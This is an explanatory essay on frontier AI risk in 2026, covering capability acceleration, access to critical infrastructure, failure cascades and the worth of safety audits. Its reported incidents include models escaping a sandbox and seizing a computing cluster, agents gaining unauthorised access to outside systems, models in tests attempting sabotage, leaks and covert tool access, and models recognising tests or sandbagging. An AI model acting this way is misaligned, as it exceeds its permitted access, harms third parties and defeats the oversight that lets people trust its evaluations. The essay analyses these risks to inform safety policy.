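Capability growth may be getting faster because AI companies use their models to build the next ones. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR roughly estimated that 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

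The public cannot check this properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it is. The think tank IFP reports that independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up across the field as of August.

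Forecasters nevertheless moved their predictions earlier. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the group's most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

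This forecast rests heavily on METR's redacted estimate. The group had itself listed serious weaknesses in extrapolating task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should steepen. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. For anyone writing rules, the size of the revision matters as much as the date. Rules should work whether the forecast is right or wrong.

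### Growth after release

A model's abilities can still improve after its weights are frozen. Users can give it tools, as people did with GPT-4, or more computation while it works. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect of extra computation on Claude Opus 5.0. They changed the surrounding software so that, between experiments, the model had to keep generating text until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) or the current experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions in advance, set criteria for abandoning an experiment, and search the literature more widely.

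Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53% more money, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. On the recent trend, a factor of 1.38 equals about 1.4 months of progress, and it required no retraining. Other changes to the software had no measurable effect; letting one model both design and code the experiments left Opus 4.8's score almost the same. Software changes can also lower the cost per run, which lets an operator afford more runs. In preliminary runs, a small change in how the software reused earlier text cut one part of the bill to about a fifth.

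In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress in coding comes from tools added to models, such as code interpreters and automatic checking, and not from better models. He offers this as a reason for calm, but for safety assessment it is closer to a reason for concern, because anyone with access to an approved model can add tools to it.

### The case that adoption matters more

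Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against this way of thinking in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change. Electric power took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is slower still in safety-critical settings. On this view, a model gains the power to do great harm only as institutions give it that power, so institutions have the time and means to govern the risk. They conclude that a doubled benchmark score changes little by itself, and that governments should mostly invest in resilience.

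Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. In May, the newsletter *Faster, Please* described American companies as reluctant to hand over work despite the record task lengths (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). Even inside AI companies, agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from capability indexes were more than 30 times longer.

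But agents have improved rapidly at the same kind of work when judged by a lower standard of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Completion rates ranged from 25% for writing certain kinds of code to 79% for monitoring training runs, and OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

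How reliable a model must be depends on who is using it. An electricity company could not tolerate an agent that fails one time in five, but an attacker can. An agent that keeps probing a server can also succeed despite frequent failures. With a 5% chance of success per attempt and 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92%. Unreliability keeps cautious institutions from adopting AI, but it protects them much less from AI used by others.

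The incidents of 2026 expose a second weakness in the argument, because they did not require any hospital or utility to adopt AI. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased. According to IFP, they had first broken out of an internal sandbox and taken over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. The Medicare agent was also in an internal test. Adoption within AI companies is not slow either. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September.

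Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds up well for most of the economy. It is weakest for AI developers, who get the newest models first and have the strongest reasons to use them right away.

### Re-testing, margins and preparation

If assessments go stale, developers can test more often. To keep growth between tests within a factor of k, the interval must be no longer than d × log₂(k) months, where d is the time in months that abilities take to double. For a limit of 1.5, that is seven months when abilities double yearly, but less than eight weeks when they double every three months. A fixed calendar therefore suits only one rate of growth. If developers instead test after each set increment, such as a given rise in a capability index or in training computation, tests become more frequent as progress speeds up. Major new tools should also trigger a test. The frequency of testing is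 limited in practice because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model.

A developer needs a safety margin between tests, so it has to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests every three months, needs another month to put safeguards in place, and allows for the factor of 1.38 from extra computation. If the ability doubles every three months, it could grow by 2^(4/3) × 1.38, or about 3.5 times, before the safeguards are ready. The developer should then act at 29% of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every year, the developer could wait until 57%.

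Uncertain measurements require an even wider margin. A cautious regulator using the upper end of METR's interval would have had to treat Opus 4.6 as a 66-hour model, although its central estimate was 12 hours. Wide margins place burdensome restrictions on many harmless models, so better tests are worth the expense. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. More tasks help less if models detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

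Automated AI research needs preparation because it could shorten the doubling time while a review is under way. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's commitment to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one.) This threshold is hard to detect as a company nears it, so a company that waits for clear proof will probably get it only after crossing. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, just short of the twofold threshold, but METR's range for the total speed-up extends well above and below twofold.

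IFP proposes that government and industry specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP concedes that the evidence for severe risks is limited, so it favours first steps that would be worthwhile anyway, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It also wants companies to publish data on how far they have automated their research. OpenAI already publishes some of this data and says the law should require every AI lab to publish it.

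## How access to critical infrastructure changes the risk

Access to critical infrastructure increases the damage an AI system can do. A mistake at an electricity company, for example, can shut down hospitals, banks and waterworks that have never used AI.

An AI system can affect infrastructure by two routes. An operator can give it authorised access, as when an electricity company gives an AI agent credentials for its grid control systems. Or somebody outside the company can use AI to help them break in, which can happen even if the company has never adopted AI.

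The two routes call for different safeguards. An operator can make authorised access safer by narrowing the agent's permissions and requiring approval for irreversible commands. It has to guard against intruders by fixing software flaws, keeping control systems off the public internet and watching for break-ins, while AI developers can restrict who uses the models that are best at hacking. Staff who can run the system by hand are useful in both cases. The routes can also combine, because an outsider who cannot reach the controls may still be able to feed false information to an AI system that has access to them.

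### When operators lose effective authority

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, reviewed research on general-purpose AI in energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. They searched for academic papers and for government and industry reports from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records, and coded the 226 they kept against 50 questions, ten for each of five aspects of risk.

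The literature focuses most on new abilities for attackers and defenders, which 157 of the included sources discussed. Hidden ways in through data or suppliers appeared in 65 sources, control over the outcome of an incident in 40, organisations' capacity to respond in 35, and how failures spread in only 23 (a source could count more than once). These figures measure how many sources discussed each topic, not how often each problem occurs.

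In their review, Thapa and colleagues conclude that operators can keep formal authority over an AI system but lose effective authority. An engineer with an override button may not realise that anything is wrong, may not understand a recommendation well enough to reject it, or may not have time to act. They attribute this to over-reliance on automated advice, systems that pursue the wrong objective in unfamiliar conditions, and decisions made too fast for people to check. Over-reliance is an old problem with automation, but they argue that persuasive AI output makes it harder to know when to trust a system.

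In one hypothetical example, a power grid's AI assistant can only give advice. It draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and an attacker tampers with one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same false information. Strict permissions would not have prevented the accident, because the assistant already had no permission to switch anything.

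Thapa and colleagues want operators to judge defences by how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour after it starts. Staff have to detect the problem, validate the alert, interpret it, escalate it, approve a response, carry it out and confirm that it worked. If each of these seven steps took three minutes, an agent that issued a command every ten seconds could issue 126 commands in those 21 minutes. A faster alarm would shorten only one of the steps.

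### AI on classified military networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) adds Oracle. The Pentagon wants the systems to combine data, improve situational awareness and support decisions. By September it was using commercial frontier models in both classified and unclassified systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

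The models' access differs greatly between systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, write that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and that agents built there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. They also cite reports that AI now helps to identify and prioritise targets in live operations. But one official told Vincent that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to their inbox. The AI available to that official is much closer to the drafting assistant than to the grid agent.

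Administrative uses of AI can also affect risk, even when the system controls no weapons. In October the Pentagon launched a pilot that uses AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Errors in labeling documents could expose a secret or keep a warning from the people who need it.

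Pistillo and colleagues argue that the government should treat AI models with access to critical infrastructure as insider risks, like employees who could misuse their authorised access deliberately or by accident. Most existing insider-risk rules refer to a person, so they may not cover AI. In tests, models have tried to sabotage work, leak information and covertly gain access to restricted tools. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to real deployments.

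It also calls the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose. This comparison understates one difference, because a flawed model may be running in thousands of copies that all share the flaw, while a disloyal analyst is one person.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws by itself and write programs that exploit them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company worried the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic therefore withheld it from general release and gave it to selected defenders so they could find and fix flaws first.

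This programme, Project Glasswing, began with partners such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promises them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate reflects how widely their software is used, not how likely an attack is.

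Outside testing supported the decision to restrict access. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities in a month*. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the flaw now has a patch.

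Restricting one model only gives defenders a head start, and how much that helps depends on what they can fix before other companies have similar models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### More flaws, slower fixes

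New entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, more than doubled in 2026. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November, and another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). In June, the official forecast for the whole year was about 66,000. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, but wider cataloguing and the addition of old records also inflated the count, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

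Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded security flaws, a share that has been stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The share is similar for flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, by mid-year. Defenders make many of the discoveries. Google reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update in July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The same article found no increase in exploited flaws in the US government's catalogue at that point.

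But if the share is stable while the total grows, the number still rises. VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its own catalogue of exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and the year's total had reached 1,363 by mid-November, so the monthly rate rose from about 80 to about 190. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but July's reassuring figures are already a poor guide to the end of the year.

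Attackers have also become faster at exploiting flaws. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Clubic reports that attackers first tried to exploit flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. That share would probably have risen if attackers were using AI to find many secret flaws before defenders did.

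Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger for Glasswing, updated on 2 November, listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. In the preceding two months, the project had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a failure.

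This criticism is partly unfair, because the ledger covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws for one release of its Firefox browser. The total of 37,966 findings is also a poor measure of danger. Of the 34 published reports on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, its maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. But Anthropic and its critics agree that people cannot check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds possible ones.

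Infrastructure operators then have to install the fixes, often on old equipment that runs continuously. According to The Next Web, US guidance recommends patching a flaw within three days if attackers are already using it and it either has a high impact or is exposed to the public. That may be impossible for a control system that engineers can shut down only twice a year. Some flaws will never be fixed because the manufacturer no longer supports the equipment. The maker of the refrigeration controllers stopped issuing patches for them in March.

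### How one failure causes others

Infrastructure systems depend on one another. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that causes an internet outage, which causes more power cuts. It also describes a possible loop in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on.

A simple model shows how much the strength of these connections matters. Suppose each failure directly causes m further failures on average. One initial failure then causes m others, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

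1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1−m)

The total is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If m reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until most of the network has failed. The table also assumes that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

| m | Expected total failures | Standard deviation | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
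|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% |

Raising m from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected damage but barely changes how often a failure stays isolated. When m is 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first failure, while about 2% involve more than 100 failures. A company could therefore see years of minor incidents and wrongly conclude that its network is safe.

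AI might lower m, the average number of further failures each failure causes, by spotting faults early and isolating them. It might also raise m by linking systems through shared software, or by acting before staff can intervene. Suppose each failure would cause an average of 1.2 others if nobody stepped in. If staff prevent half of these, m is 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5 failures, including the first. If automation leaves staff time to prevent only a fifth, m is 0.96 and the expected total is 25.

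In real networks, m changes as components become overloaded or engineers disconnect them. Nobody has a good estimate of m for infrastructure that relies on AI. Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence on cascades involving AI as sparse, partly because such cascades are hard to observe. The model is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting the size of a disaster.

### One model used by many operators

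Operators that share a model can fail at the same moment, whereas a cascade takes time to spread. Suppose 20 electricity companies each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18%, and the chance that all 20 fail together is practically zero. If every failure comes from a defect in a model they all use, the chance of any failure drops to 1%, but all 20 companies fail at once when it happens. The expected number of failures per year is 0.2 in both cases.

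Even if only a tenth of each company's risk comes from the shared model, the chance of all 20 failing together is still 1 in 1,000 per year. Simultaneous failures are worse than the same number spread over several years, because neighbouring companies cannot lend each other power, spare parts or repair crews. These failures can also start many cascades at once. In the cascade model above, 20 initial failures lead to an expected total of 200 when m is 0.9.

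Kolt and colleagues give two reasons to expect such failures to be correlated. Defects in a general-purpose model carry over into the many products built on it, and an attack that works against one model can also work against others with a similar design. According to Thapa and colleagues, one compromise could also reach many operators through shared components outside the model, such as software libraries, document collections and update channels.

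### Manual fallback and safety traditions

Many engineers would object that these sectors have dealt with computer failures for decades. Power companies have backup equipment and emergency procedures, hospitals can return to paper, and both tend to be slow to trust new technology. On this view, staff would treat a faulty AI system like any other failed component, switching it off and carrying on.

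The record so far partly supports this objection. Neither the review by Thapa and colleagues nor the reports of the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches document a large infrastructure failure caused by AI. The grid accident in the review is hypothetical, and the Medicare breach did not interrupt anyone's care. Saboteurs damaged refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, in an attack that France attributes to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but Clubic's account mentions no role for AI. Smaller failures involving AI could still have gone unnoticed, since an operator may record a bad automated recommendation as human error.

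Manual fallback works only if somebody notices the problem in time and still knows how to run the system without AI. Staff who rarely run it manually will get slower at it, and a company that has cut its control-room team because of AI may not have enough people. Fallback is also easier when only one company's system fails than when all of its neighbours need the same emergency crews at once.

The sectors' caution protects them against hasty use of AI, but the long testing and old equipment that come with it leave known flaws open to intruders for longer. The objection therefore applies more strongly to authorised access than to break-ins.

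### Limiting access

The principle of least privilege means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether the AI needs a given affordance, then considering every action it would make possible, including harmful ones, and restricting permissions accordingly. They also recommend that operators test whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The grid agent, for example, might be allowed to read all the sensors but control only a few devices, through software that rejects any command outside fixed limits.

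Thapa and colleagues propose a similar approach, called bounded deployment, which uses read-only modes, requires approval for risky actions, and separates systems that give advice from systems that act. False advice can also cause accidents, so operators need to verify the sources an assistant uses. Knowing where a document or model came from helps staff find and remove a compromised one, though it does not prove that the document or model is safe.

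Some uses of AI are too dangerous to allow under any set of permissions. Direct control of nuclear weapons is the clearest example, because one mistaken launch could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it. Banning it also removes the need to prove in advance how reliable the AI would be in a crisis that no test can reproduce.

However, a customer can get around one supplier's ban on certain uses by switching to another supplier. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, Noury reports, and Anthropic sued. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. A lasting ban therefore has to bind the customer, through law or the customer's own rules.

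Fallback to human control needs regular testing. An electricity company could disconnect the grid agent without warning during a quiet period and measure how long its engineers take to regain full control. If they need 20 minutes, the agent should not have permissions that would let it do irreversible damage in less than 20 minutes. Some tests should assume that neighbouring companies have lost access to the same model and cannot help.

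Using several suppliers reduces the chance that all the companies fail together. If the 20 companies split equally between two independent models, each with a 1% annual chance of failure, the chance of all 20 failing in the same year would drop from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance of at least ten failing would rise from 1% to about 2%, because either model could fail. The split is worthwhile if ten companies can support the other ten, but not if losing half the grid is already a catastrophe.

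The Pentagon has adopted multiple suppliers for a different reason. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, mainly because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. Some of the Pentagon's eight suppliers mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so having eight suppliers does not mean having eight independent models. Even two different models will both stop if they run in the same data centre and it loses power.

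## How much a safety audit lowers the risk

A safety audit, whether of a model, a deployment or a developer's safety claims, changes what people know about a system but doesn't change the system itself. If auditors find that the grid agent sometimes exceeds its limits, the agent stays just as dangerous until the electricity company fixes it, restricts it or switches it off.

### What a pass is worth

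Three probabilities determine how much a pass should reassure the company. The prior, p, is the chance, before the audit, that the system is dangerous. The sensitivity, s, is the chance that auditors flag a dangerous system. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that they flag a safe one.

The systems that pass are a mixture. Some are dangerous ones that the auditors missed, which make up a share p(1−s) of all systems. The rest are safe ones that they correctly cleared, a share (1−p)(1−f). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the dangerous share by the sum of the two:

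P(dangerous | pass) = p(1−s) / [p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−f)]

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. If they wrongly fail 10% of the 900 safe systems, 810 safe systems pass. If they catch 90% of the dangerous systems, the other 10 pass too. The share of dangerous systems is then 10% before the audit and about 1.2% (10 of 820) among those that pass.

| Sensitivity | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
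|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the auditors flag dangerous and safe systems equally often, so their verdict gives the company no information about whether its system is dangerous.

A second audit helps if it can catch what the first one missed. If two audits were independent and each had 50% sensitivity, passing both would cut the chance of danger from 5.8% after the first pass to 3.3%. If the second team repeats the same tests and gets the same results, the chance stays at 5.8%, and further repeats don't lower it.

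An audit lowers the risk only if someone acts on its findings. At 90% sensitivity, auditors flag 90 of the 100 dangerous systems, but if companies fix or withdraw only half of those, 55 remain in use. An audit that flags only 50 of the dangerous systems also leaves 55 in use if companies fix or withdraw 90% of those. False alarms make companies less likely to act. Even at 90% sensitivity, half the flagged systems are safe, and a company that has delayed several harmless products will be tempted to dismiss the next warning.

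Nobody knows p, s or f for the most advanced AI models. The formula is still useful for working out which weaknesses in an audit matter most.

### What auditors get to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. These assessors often cannot tell under what conditions a company ran its tests, or whether it left out bad results. When developers grant private access, they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The paper calls for auditors to interview staff and to examine the model's internals, the training process, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power.

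How much danger an audit detects also depends on where auditors look. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an examiner draws a conclusion about a whole company from one component. Even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because that agent was running in an internal test. If auditors cover 60% of the places where a danger could arise and detect 80% of the dangers there, their overall sensitivity is only 48%. METR tried to cover more of these places in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

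Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own records is a rare case in which someone later found what a search had missed. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

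The original search therefore found three of the four incidents now known. It missed the fourth because it did not cover the right places. Preparing for an outside review exposed this mistake before the reviewers had read anything.

The second search also gives an idea of how long an audit could take, because it covered 481 million transcripts. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If each of them read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, the six would need more than 600 working years to read them all. Anthropic used automatic filters to narrow the transcripts to 9.2 million and had Claude read those, which would have taken the six people about 12 working years. Auditors will have to use AI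 in the same way, and if they use the company's own model, they have to consider whether it would miss misbehaviour like its own.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would still rather they have this access than not. He worries that a small team will find real problems in the areas it has time to reach, and that others will take its silence about the rest as a sign that there are no problems there.

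### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Suppose a test would catch 90% of dangerous models, but half of them recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test would then catch only 45% of them, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous would rise from 1.2% to 6.4%.

Models now suspect tests very often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of one leading model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as people intend.)

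A good score from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence than the same score from one that suspects nothing. This figure doesn't make 96% of the results worthless, though, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. The figure would also mean less if the model were equally suspicious during real work, because it could not then use its suspicion to tell the two apart. The danger is a model that recognises tests reliably, seldom mistakes real work for a test, and has a reason to behave differently.

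Anthropic accepts much of this. In a risk report described by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They could also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve their chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. More realistic tests should help, but methods for measuring whether a model has recognised a test are imperfect.

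Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that has learned to expect tests might treat a real hospital's server as part of an exercise.

Some tests would mislead even if the model did not detect that it was being tested. Anthropic gives the example of scoring a model by how often it refuses questions about suicide. A model that refuses them all gets a perfect score but helps nobody in a crisis. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company also warns that a model may handle a first message well but respond badly by the fifth. A test made of single questions will therefore miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

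### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks from its own models. The part on misalignment rests on a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. The company lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

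Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's evaluation on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered METR employee-level access, so they did not have that access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

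The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a long, concealed act of sabotage poses little risk of one, even if its training has gone wrong and nobody is watching it closely. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

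Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident in the sensitivity of Anthropic's methods, meaning the chance that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their low estimate of the risk came mostly from their prior, which Anthropic's tests had done little to lower.

Because the finding rests on limited capability, it has to be checked again for each new model. METR's later work suggests that the margin is shrinking. On 5 November, after seeing a great deal of private data, it published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

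The same day, METR released its heavily redacted estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

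Even if McCandlish is right, readers who cannot check the redacted evidence have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters more than it would if everything were public.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics think this falls well short of independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

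Gyges wrote this criticism in September, before the October agreement. Under that agreement, METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. The agreement addresses part of the criticism, but Anthropic still chose its auditor and can presumably end the arrangement.

The best evidence on how much such arrangements matter comes from audits of air and water pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other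 technicians re-measured some of the emissions, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, they caught only 12% (7/59) of the plants over the limit, and a pass lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit only from 59% to 56%.

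Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If false passes for particulates fell by that proportion and there were no false alarms, a plant that passed would have had a 20% chance of being in violation instead of 56%. The plants also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result matters more, because it means better information led to less pollution. Duflo and colleagues changed assignment, payment and checking together, so a regulator can't tell from the experiment which of these changes it could leave out.

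AI auditors face the same conflict of interest. An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract, or for continued access, has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

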